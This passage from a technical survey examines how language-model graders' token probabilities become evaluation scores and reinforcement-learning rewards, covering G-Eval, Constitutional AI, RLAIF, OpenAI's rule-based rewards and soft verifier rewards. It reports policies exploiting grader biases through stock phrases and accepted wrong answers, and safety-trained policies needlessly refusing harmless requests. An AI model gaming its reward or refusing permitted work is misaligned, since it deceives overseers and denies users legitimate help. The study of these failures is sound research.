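The best earlier method, a trained evaluator called UniEval, had a Spearman correlation of 0.474, and one version of ROUGE had 0.165. Weighting raised GPT-4's correlation by only 0.012, about as much as the generated evaluation steps did, and GPT-4 had a higher correlation than UniEval even without weighting. GPT-3.5's correlation rose more with weighting, by 0.055.

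Weighting lowered GPT-4's score on Kendall's measure, which compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. A tied pair counts as neither. Liu and colleagues argue that the unweighted ratings benefit from their many ties. That is plausible, since a grader that gives close pairs equal ratings avoids ordering them wrongly. It also suggests that the weighted score orders those pairs correctly less often than it does the rest.

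### Where the gain comes from

Both of those graders are long out of date. Wang and colleagues later found that the expected score usually beat the most likely rating, and their comparison shows why. The table gives their results on RewardBench for two graders that rated each response from 1 to 9 without written reasoning.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely rating | 84.0% | 72.2% |
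| Accuracy of the expected score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied on the most likely rating | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the expected score on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

Ties count as half right, so replacing GPT-4o's ties with choices that are right 72% of the time should add 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. On pairs that did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. The expected score therefore helps mainly by breaking ties, and it breaks roughly three in ten of them incorrectly.

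When Wang and colleagues switched to a finer scale of 1–99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The accuracy of the expected score also fell, to 86.7%. GPT-4o gave round numbers more probability than their neighbors. In one test on that scale, a multiple of five had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for an adjacent number.

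Other ways of using the distribution gave little further improvement. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a much lower rating raised accuracy on the 1–9 scale to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

A wide distribution is only weak evidence that people would disagree about a response. On a dataset with several human ratings per response, the spread of GPT-4o's distribution correlated at 0.24 to 0.36 with the spread of the human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For complexity and verbosity, the correlation was close to zero.

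### Written reasoning before the rating

G-Eval's form asks for the rating immediately. Because written reasoning narrows the distribution, it brings the expected score closer to the most likely rating and leaves it fewer ties to break. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on RewardBench accuracy:

| Grader | Reasoning | Most likely rating | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 2.3 |
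| GPT-4o | no | 84.0% | 88.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 72.2% | 79.3% | 7.1 |

Llama grades clearly better without the explanation. For GPT-4o, the explanation hardly matters with the expected score, and on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, the version with reasoning was ahead by 0.4 points. Each grader wrote only one short explanation per judgment, so the test does not cover averaging over several explanations. It is also weak evidence about newer models trained to reason at length before they answer.

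### When the weighted score fails

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested more graders and found that weighting made some graders' scores much worse.

The study first tested ordinary ratings from twelve graders. Each grader wrote feedback on a response and then rated its overall quality, repeating this ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent graders gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. These ratings vary far more than the verdicts on narrow rubric criteria described earlier, so averaging can remove more noise. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in 42.5% of the pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one.

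The researchers then asked for a rating from 0 to 10 with no feedback and computed the expected score. The table compares this score with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. Pairwise accuracy is an average over ten sets of preferences. The ranking correlation measures how closely each grader's ranking of 22 models' responses to the same prompt matched GPT-5 Mini's ranking.

| Grader | Accuracy, ordinary rating | Accuracy, expected score | Ranking correlation, ordinary rating | Ranking correlation, expected score |
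|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The first three graders improved on both measures, although weighting may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt also changed and the written feedback was removed. But the two methods' correlations with individual ratings by people or GPT-4 were within 0.01 of each other for all three graders.

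Qwen3 14B's expected scores ranked responses slightly worse than chance. Two larger Qwen models also lost accuracy. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration, but the same Qwen3 model did well when they asked whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes", with 78% accuracy and a ranking correlation of 0.41.

The real cause may be how the models split numbers into tokens, though the paper does not test this. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a rating of 10 starts with the token "1". The other three graders in the table have a single token for 10. Suppose a Qwen grader rates an excellent response 10 with probability 0.5, 9 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.2. The expected score is 9.3. Code that reads only the first token counts the 10 as a 1 and computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, which is lower than the score of a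 mediocre response rated 7 with certainty. This error would lower the scores of the best responses most, which could produce a negative correlation.

### Reading the probabilities correctly

A scale from 1 to 5 avoids the problem. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used this scale with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, after checking that each digit was one token. The code ran the prompt through the model once (a forward pass), without generating any text, and read the probabilities of the five digits at the position where the answer would begin. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with expert ratings on SummEval, so models in this family can give useful expected scores.

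When the grader does write an answer, the code has to find the rating in it. For example, in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate 96,800 journal articles on the British four-star scale for research quality, using only their titles and abstracts. One answer was "Score: 3*", in which the digit is the fourth token. For each position, OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens with their log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of their probabilities. Raising *e* to a token's log-probability recovers its probability.

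| Token in fourth position | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.00323 | 0.99678 |
| 2 | −5.75323 | 0.00317 |
| 4 | −9.87823 | 0.00005 |
| a space | −17.378 | almost 0 |
| three | −19.628 | almost 0 |

The code keeps the three digits, divides each digit's probability by the sum of all three probabilities, and gives the missing rating, 1, a probability of zero. The expected score is 2.997.

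Dividing by the sum made almost no difference in Narayanan's runs, where the combined probability of the digits was never below 0.9997, but it can matter. Suppose a grader gives "4" a probability of 0.90 and "The" a probability of 0.10, because it might start with a sentence. Without the division, the score is 3.6, so the response loses 0.4 because of the grader's choice of format. Dividing by 0.90 brings the score back to 4. Division can also hide a failure. If the digits have a combined probability of only 0.02, the grader was about to write something else, but the result still looks like a normal score. The code should therefore record the combined probability before dividing.

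For open models, Wang and colleagues wrote the start of the answer, for example "Rating A:", so that the rating had to come next. Otherwise, when the format did not show where the rating was, they used the last position where the rating tokens had a combined probability above 0.5. If there was no such position, they gave the response the lowest rating. This is harmless in a benchmark if it happens rarely, but in training it would penalize the policy for the grader's formatting mistakes. Some graders cannot answer in the required form at all. Prometheus, a model trained to write feedback before its rating, had an accuracy of zero when Girrbach and colleagues asked it for only the number.

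The method also requires the provider to return token probabilities. Google's Gemini did not do so when Thelwall and Yang wrote, and a developer in that position has to average samples instead, as G-Eval did with GPT-4. Even when probabilities are returned, they can change between identical requests. Five requests about one article gave expected scores of 3.10, 3.18, 3.08, 3.18 and 3.08. The earlier calculation that soft verdicts have no sampling noise holds only if the same input always gives the same probabilities, which a commercial service may not guarantee.

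Asking the grader to state its probabilities was a poor substitute for using token probabilities in this study. For health and life sciences articles, GPT-4o mini assigned 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% to one, two, three and four stars in more than half of its answers. Scores computed from the stated percentages had a much weaker correlation with research quality, approximated by the average rating of each article's university department. The token-based score did better than the most likely rating from the same prompt, and it had the highest correlation of all the methods in 24 of 34 fields. Landesberg found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, which is consistent with this result because calibrated scores need not distinguish between responses.

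### From evaluation to training

None of the studies above trained a policy on expected scores, though some later systems use them as training rewards. Wang and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the uses they did not explore. A higher correlation with human ratings is encouraging, but it might not lead to a better policy, for several reasons.

The correlation depends heavily on who the human raters are. SummEval has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers for the same summaries. The 32-billion-parameter grader had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the grader's did. Narayanan found the same pattern with the grader's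 most likely rating, so choosing between that and the probability-weighted score does not determine whose standards the policy would learn.

The texts also vary more than those in training. SummEval compares 16 systems, and the ranking test by Girrbach and colleagues compares 22. The responses in a GRPO group all come from a single policy, so they are likely to be closer in quality, and the grader has to order more close pairs, where the expected score is least accurate. GRPO also magnifies tiny gaps between scores when it divides by the standard deviation. Rank correlations ignore the size of gaps, so they do not show whether these tiny ones reflect real differences in quality.

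Finally, a policy in training, unlike a fixed set of summaries, can learn to exploit the grader's biases. Liu and colleagues used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score summaries by GPT-3.5 and by professional writers. GPT-3.5's summaries received higher average scores even when human judges had preferred the writers' versions. The judges agreed with one another very little, so their preferences are an uncertain standard. Still, Liu and colleagues warned that a model trained on such scores could overfit to the grader's criteria instead of learning to write better text.

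## Grader probabilities in Constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Anthropic trained a model on grader probabilities the year before G-Eval appeared. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label any responses as harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had language models apply them. They first had the assistant criticize and revise its own responses, then trained it on the revisions. The next stage, reinforcement learning, used grader probabilities.

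### Soft preference labels

The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt likely to elicit a harmful response. The grader, a separate language model, then received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". The normalized probabilities of (A) and (B) became the label, for example 0.60 and 0.40.

Bai and colleagues made 182,831 of these comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the mixture and used the score it gives a single response as the reward. The soft value therefore affected the policy only through the preference model.

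A preference model of this kind turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that the first response is better. If the better response has label t, the training loss is lowest when its score exceeds the other response's score by ln(t / (1 − t)).

| Label for the better response | Score difference that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
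| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | infinite |

In practice, the other comparisons and limited training keep the difference between the scores finite, but a hard label always pushes them further apart, even if the two responses are nearly equal. Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones when the grader answered immediately. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they had found on their own test questions. They describe the improvement as a qualitative impression and give no figures for it.

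### Clamping after written reasoning

The larger graders chose the better response more often when they reasoned step by step first. However, the reasoning usually named the preferred option, so the probability labels taken after it were near 0 or 1 even when the decision had been close. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

Bai and colleagues fixed this by clamping the labels, which moves any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 0.20 to 0.80 helped slightly and 0.40 to 0.60 helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Clamping to the narrower range leaves a label of 0.55 unchanged but turns 0.98 into 0.60, which reduces the best-fitting score difference for that label from 3.89 to 0.41.

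Nearly all the labels were extreme, so clamping changed them to 0.40 or 0.60. A clamped label is then effectively a hard verdict with less influence on training. Clamping limits how much one wrong comparison can affect the preference model, but it does not show which comparisons were close. Averaging over several chains of reasoning could recover some of that information. With five chains, the grader was slightly more accurate in a separate test, but using five for every training comparison would have required generating over 900,000 chains.

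Clamping may also have helped for a reason unrelated to calibration. It applied only to the harmlessness labels, not to the human helpfulness labels used to train the same preference model, so it probably weakened harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Bai and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than ones trained on human feedback. But with too much training, the assistants became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Soft labels offer little protection against this, because the policy can still exploit a phrase that the preference model scores slightly too high.

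### An expected rating as the reward

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also trained a reward model on soft preference labels, using Google's PaLM 2 models as graders. They had the grader compare each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the two distributions, because the smallest grader chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs. Averaging reduces the effect of this bias. If the grader gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the averaged label is 0.5 and favors neither response.

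Their second method, direct RLAIF, used no reward model. The grader rated one response at a time from 1 to 10, and the reward was the expected score, as in G-Eval, rescaled to between −1 and 1. An expected score of 6.4 becomes a reward of 0.2. The table shows how often human raters preferred each trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts. Both policies were trained on feedback from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

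| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on soft labels, against the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Direct expected score, against the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Direct expected score, against the reward-model policy | 60% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct score did better because it did not rely on a reward model, which loses information in training and goes out of date as the policy's responses change. Rating responses one at a time also avoided position bias. No run used the most likely whole-number rating as the reward, so the results do not show how much the expected score contributed.

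Lee and colleagues found that averaging over sampled reasoning made their labels worse. One chain of reasoning at temperature 0 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, while the average of 16 chains agreed 76.2% of the time at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% at temperature 1. Using four chains instead of 16 changed these averages by at most 0.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suspected that random sampling produced poorer reasoning. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from the same technique, so a developer would need to check whether a grader loses more accuracy from random sampling than it gains from averaging.

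### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The early method most like a modern rubric came from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted detailed control over how a chatbot refuses. Their policy required a short apology and a plain refusal for requests such as criminal advice, a more sympathetic refusal for people talking about self-harm, and a normal answer for requests that sound dangerous but are safe.

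OpenAI started from a reward model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness. This model did not reliably score a good refusal higher than a bad one, or higher than a response with the forbidden content. The rule-based reward corrects this in four steps.

1. The developers write propositions, which are short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". There are 21 in all.
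2. A grader reads the response with a separate prompt for each proposition and is told to answer only yes or no. The code uses the token probabilities to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true.
3. The code multiplies the relevant probabilities to get a probability for each of five classes of response, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and rescales them to add up to 1. The propositions and classes together give 20 features for a plain refusal.
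4. The rule-based reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fitted weight. The training code adds it to the helpfulness score.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on artificial examples. For each prompt, a model wrote one ideal response and three worse ones, and the written policy determined their order. The fitting procedure minimizes a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

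loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code. Response A briefly apologizes and refuses, B refuses and lectures the user about morals, and C writes the code. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses three propositions and three classes, and only the classes have weights. A response is ideal if it refuses, is not judgmental and has no disallowed content. It is unacceptable if it is judgmental but has no disallowed content. The figures are made up.

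| | A: short refusal | B: lecture | C: writes the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Judgmental | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Class "ideal" | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Class "unacceptable" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Class "disallowed" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based reward | 1.82 | 0.06 | −2.00 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
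| Total reward | 2.02 | 0.96 | −0.50 |

For B, the products are 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.279 for "ideal", 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686 for "unacceptable" and 0.02 for "disallowed". Dividing each by their sum, 0.985, gives the class probabilities. The class weights are 2 for ideal, −2/3 for unacceptable and −2 for disallowed. The helpfulness score alone would rank the responses in reverse order, but the total ranks them correctly, with each at least 1 ahead of the next. If the weights were half as large, A would lead B by only 0.18, and the hinge loss would push the weights up.

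Now suppose the grader gives B a probability of only 0.45 for judgmental language. With soft verdicts, B's total rises to 1.61, still below A's. With verdicts thresholded at 0.5, both refusals count as ideal and get the same rule-based reward of 2.00. The helpfulness score then determines the ranking, and B wins 2.90 to 2.20. A tie on the rules is worse here than in a pure rubric reward, because another signal breaks it and may favor the wrong response.

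### Grader accuracy and fitted weights

Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader, the largest about the size of GPT-4, on 518 responses that they had labeled by hand. The ranking error in the next table is how often the total reward put a worse response above the ideal one in the artificial examples.

| Grader | Average accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, plain refusals | Ranking errors, sympathetic refusals | Ranking errors, safe requests |
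|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The small grader was wrong about nearly a third of the propositions but misranked fewer than 1% of plain refusals. Its probabilities may have been informative even where its yes/no verdicts were not. On 13 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of the small and extra small graders add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always "no". Hard verdicts from such a grader would be of little use, because nearly every response would get the same one. But its probabilities could still differ, for example 0.10 for a lecture and 0.02 for a polite refusal, and a large fitted weight could amplify that difference.

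Fitting the weights can also correct for miscalibration that makes a proposition count for more or less than intended. If the grader's probabilities for judgmental language differ between responses by only half as much as they should, doubling that proposition's weight restores its intended effect on the reward.

The correction is limited because a single weight can rescale the grader's probabilities but cannot fix a nonlinear error in them. It also cannot help if the grader misses a particular kind of lecture altogether. The weights stay fixed during training, while the policy moves away from the artificial examples they were fitted on. The ranking errors are probably too low, because Mu and colleagues had used the rule-based rewards to filter those examples.

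Training runs with graders of different sizes support this caution. The policies were about equally safe with every grader, but those trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. The style of their refusals got worse with the mid-sized graders and was good again only with the largest. The medium grader had made very few errors when ranking refusals in the artificial examples, so good rankings there did not guarantee good behavior after training.

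Fitting the weights worked better than setting them by hand. In one set of runs, 76.7% of refusals had the ideal style with fitted weights, compared with 2.9% with hand-set weights from −1 to 1 and 67.5% with those same hand-set weights multiplied by ten. The hand-set weights also led to more refusals of safe requests.

### Safety and over-refusal

The main experiment compared three large policies. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on human safety rankings, and the third with the helpfulness model plus the rule-based reward. Researchers judged the responses without knowing which policy wrote them. A separate moderation model checked responses to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

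| Training | No unsafe content, human judges | Safe requests answered, human judges | No unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 73.7% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.9% |

The policy trained with the rule-based reward was slightly less safe than the one trained on human safety data, but it avoided most of the needless refusals. For example, the policy trained on human safety data refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball. All three policies scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

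Part of the difference comes from the human data. The first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model did not learn to penalize refusing them. Mu and colleagues added more such examples before the comparison above. A grader that scores responses during training can penalize a needless refusal as soon as the policy writes one, whether its verdicts are soft or hard.

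### Where the soft value enters

| | Constitutional AI | Direct RLAIF | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value | Probability that one response is better | Expected rating from 1 to 10 | Probability that each proposition is true |
| Its role | Label for a preference model | The whole reward | Feature in part of the reward |
| Correction for miscalibration | Clamping by hand, after written reasoning | None | Fitted weights |
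| Soft and hard verdicts compared in training | Yes, without figures | No | No |

The preference model in Constitutional AI learns to reproduce its labels, so overconfident labels exaggerate differences in reward unless someone corrects them first. Direct RLAIF does not weigh separate criteria against each other, so stretching the whole reward scale would not change which response scores higher. It would still affect training, because training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. None of the three systems used GRPO, which would have canceled the stretching.

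These papers offer little evidence for soft verdicts. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they carry more information than hard ones, but did not train a policy on hard labels for comparison. Mu and colleagues converted the grader's probabilities to yes-or-no answers only to evaluate finished policies. Wang and colleagues note that several early users of the expected score, including Lee and colleagues, recommended it without testing it against the most likely rating.

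### Later methods

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubric-based rewards as a later use of the grading methods that first replaced human preference labels. In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote its constitution, replacing the list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Its Claude models use the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses.

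OpenAI used rule-based rewards in its safety training from the launch of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. For GPT-5 it moved to a different approach, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. The policy no longer has to decide between refusing and complying, and can give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details. The reward is

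reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both lie between 0 and 1. They are multiplied, so a serious violation, which gets a safety score of 0, cancels any amount of helpfulness. If they were added, a very helpful response could make up for the violation. Borderline or minor violations get safety scores between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.5 reflects how bad the response is as well as how unsure the grader is.

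In a controlled comparison, the new training made responses safer to requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, while safety on other requests stayed similar. Yuan and colleagues changed both the example responses and the reward, so the gain cannot be credited to graded safety scores alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

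Multiplying the scores means that an error in the middle of the safety scale can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a correct safety score of 0.5, while a general answer has a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a safety score of 1. Their rewards are 0.45 and 0.60, so the policy learns to give the general answer. If the grader overrates the detailed answer's safety at 0.8, its reward rises to 0.72 and the policy learns to give that answer instead.

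## Training on a verifier's probability or on its hard answer

Bai and colleagues reported that soft labels worked better than hard ones, but gave no figures. Three later papers compare policies trained on each kind of verdict and report the scores. The largest comparison, in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), uses exam questions with known answers. This is simpler than rubric grading because the grader makes only one yes-or-no decision per response.

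### Checking an answer against a reference

The grader, which the paper calls a verifier, sees the question, the last line of the policy's response and an expert's reference answer. It answers yes if the two answers match and no if they don't, without writing any reasoning. The hard reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The soft reward is

- P(yes), if the verifier answers yes
- 1 − P(no), if it answers no
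- 0, if it answers anything else.

When P(yes) and P(no) add up to 1, the first two cases are the same, and the soft reward is the verdict-token probability. Otherwise the formula gives a response a higher reward for a no than for a yes. For example, if "yes" has probability 0.36, "no" has 0.54 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the reward is 0.36 for a yes and 0.46 for a no. Dividing by the combined probability, as described earlier, would give 0.40 in both cases. This probably mattered little here, since a verifier that nearly always answers yes or no leaves almost no probability for other tokens.

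Su and colleagues used two verifiers, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 160,000 of the large model's hard verdicts. On mathematics, policies reached 62.7% with the large verifier and 62.5% with the trained small one, but only 58.8% with a 7B model that had no such training. Because the small verifier learned from the large one's verdicts, its probability is an estimate of how often the large model would accept similar responses, which may differ from how often they are correct.

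The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from each of two datasets. The mathematics questions came from Chinese elementary, middle and high schools, with reference answers averaging 34 to 54 words. The multi-subject questions came from college exams in at least 48 subjects. They were originally multiple-choice, but Su and colleagues removed the options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

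They repeated the comparison with three training algorithms. REINFORCE, the basic method, strengthens each response in proportion to its reward. RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question, and REINFORCE++ adds stabilizing techniques from PPO. In all three, the code normalized rewards over a whole batch, which avoids most of the magnification GRPO causes within a single group. The table shows the percentage of test questions each policy answered correctly.

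| Algorithm | Verifier | Mathematics, hard | Mathematics, soft | Multi-subject, hard | Multi-subject, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

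The two rewards performed about equally on mathematics. On the multi-subject questions, the soft reward scored an average of 1.7 points higher, but the whole advantage came from REINFORCE and RLOO. With hard verdicts from the 72B verifier, switching from REINFORCE to REINFORCE++ raised the score from 26.6% to 30.3%, as much as switching to soft verdicts did.

The multi-subject test had 6,000 questions, so the choice of questions gives each difference a standard error of at most about 0.8 points. The gains with REINFORCE are too large to come from that alone. But each score appears to come from a single training run, and runs seem to vary a lot. In a separate experiment, RLOO with the 7B verifier and hard verdicts scored 30.8% after training on 20,000 questions, while the same combination scored 28.1% in the table after training on 30,000. Something other than the form of the reward, perhaps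 the selection of questions or chance, caused this 2.7-point difference, which is larger than the gain from soft verdicts in either RLOO comparison.

The 72B model also graded the test responses, giving one hard verdict per response. A policy that had learned during training to produce wrong answers that this model accepts would therefore have scored too high on the test as well. This is less of a worry because the 72B model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

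A reward between 0 and 1 helps only if it measures the right thing. Su and colleagues also tried rewards that did not use a language model. The hard version checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the soft version measured how many words the two shared. With RLOO, the soft version lowered the multi-subject score from 26.3% to 16.6% and the mathematics score from 58.5% to 44.6%. They suspect that it penalized correct answers for containing extra words.

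### Does ambiguity explain the gain?

Su and colleagues suggest that soft scores helped on the multi-subject questions because they are more conservative when an answer is ambiguous. They argue that on mathematics the verifier was probably almost certain every time, so the two rewards were nearly identical. The most direct test of this explanation would be the share of verdicts with a probability between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, which the paper does not report.

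The available figures give the explanation little support. Agreement between the 72B model and GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.88 on the multi-subject questions and above 0.86 on mathematics. It should have been lower on the multi-subject questions if those answers had been much harder to judge. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the 72B model made little difference on either dataset, so there was probably little sampling noise for a soft score to remove.

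The gains by field are also inconclusive. Averaged over the six comparisons, soft verdicts added 3.0 points in the humanities, 2.1 in science and mathematics, 1.8 in the social sciences and 1.2 in applied subjects. The large gain in the humanities fits the ambiguity explanation, but science and mathematics gained more than the social sciences. Ambiguity can't explain why the advantage disappeared with REINFORCE++ on the same questions and with the same verifiers.

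The soft score is only partly "conservative". Compared with a threshold at 0.5, it gives less credit to an answer with a probability of 0.6 but more to one with 0.4. The verifier was prompted to answer no whenever a solution was unclear or incomplete, so many borderline answers probably fell below 0.5, where the soft score gives more credit. If the code samples its hard verdicts, as the paper's formula does, the soft and hard rewards are equal on average.

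Another possible explanation is that soft scores give partial credit for near misses. Before training, the policy answered 43.4% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 15.0% of the multi-subject ones. With hard verdicts, most of its early multi-subject responses therefore earned 0, however close they were. A soft score might give 0.20 to a close answer and 0.01 to one that was far off. This would explain why the gain appeared only on the harder dataset, but not why it depended on the algorithm. One could test this explanation by keeping the soft values below 0.5 and rounding the others up to 1. If partial credit is the cause, most of the gain should remain.

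### SERPO: soft verdicts on rubric criteria

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a rubric in *SERPO*. Their method trains a model on a fixed set of prompts without reference answers or an outside grader. One frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric for each prompt, and another grades the responses. GRPO trains the policy on groups of eight responses.

The grader judges one criterion at a time. It writes a short explanation citing evidence in the response, then answers "true" or "false". The code computes q, the verdict-token probability of "true", from the log-probabilities of the two words at that position. If the code can't find both words, it leaves the criterion out of the reward. If more than 20% of the verdicts for a response are missing, the response gets 0, which penalizes the policy for the grader's failure.

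Some criteria describe faults. In one of the paper's examples, a woman in her third trimester asks about persistent headaches, which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition. A negative criterion might be that the response offers false reassurance. Here "true" means that the response has the fault, so its score is 1 − q. A response with a 0.30 probability of false reassurance scores 0.70 on that criterion.

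Subtracting from 1 works only if the grader reverses its verdict when the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, open models usually failed to do this. A grader that answers "true" because a response avoids the fault would give a good response a score near 0. The prompt in *SERPO* warns against this mistake, but if the grader makes it anyway, using a soft verdict doesn't prevent the wrong score.

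### Stretching the scores between good and bad answers

Writing an explanation first tends to push the probabilities toward 0 or 1, leaving only small differences between responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues stretch these differences using earlier responses to the same prompt. Each time the policy answers a prompt, the code picks three responses whose total scores are far apart and stores them as Good, Normal and Bad. The archive covers the last three such visits. For each criterion, the code then computes

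rescaled score = (score − Bad average) / (Good average − Bad average)

It clips results to between 0 and 1, and skips the rescaling if the Good and Bad averages differ by less than 0.05. If the Good responses average 0.98 on a criterion and the Bad ones 0.90, scores of 0.94 and 0.97 become 0.5 and 0.875, so the gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.375.

Stretching could also turn a meaningless difference into a large one. The weights limit this danger because a criterion gets a higher weight if its original scores vary widely across the archive and rank Good above Normal above Bad.

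| | Good | Normal | Bad | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Criterion 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

After rescaling, the scores on both criteria run from 0 to 1, but the second has 43 times the weight of the first. Criterion 1 matters only if the responses score nearly the same on everything else.

The paper describes the rescaling as calibration, but it does not compare the scores with human judgment. The grader's own scores determine which responses count as Good. If it overrates confident answers, they enter the Good archive, and the formula gives full marks to new answers like them. The upper limit also creates new ties, because every response at or above the Good average gets 1.

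### The comparison with hard verdicts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B with hard verdicts. The next table compares it with the full method after training on 500 HealthBench prompts. The other two benchmarks in the table also test medical knowledge, but the policy did not train on them.

| Policy | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
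| Trained with hard verdicts | 46.7 | 53.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained with soft verdicts | 49.8 | 54.7 | 62.5 |

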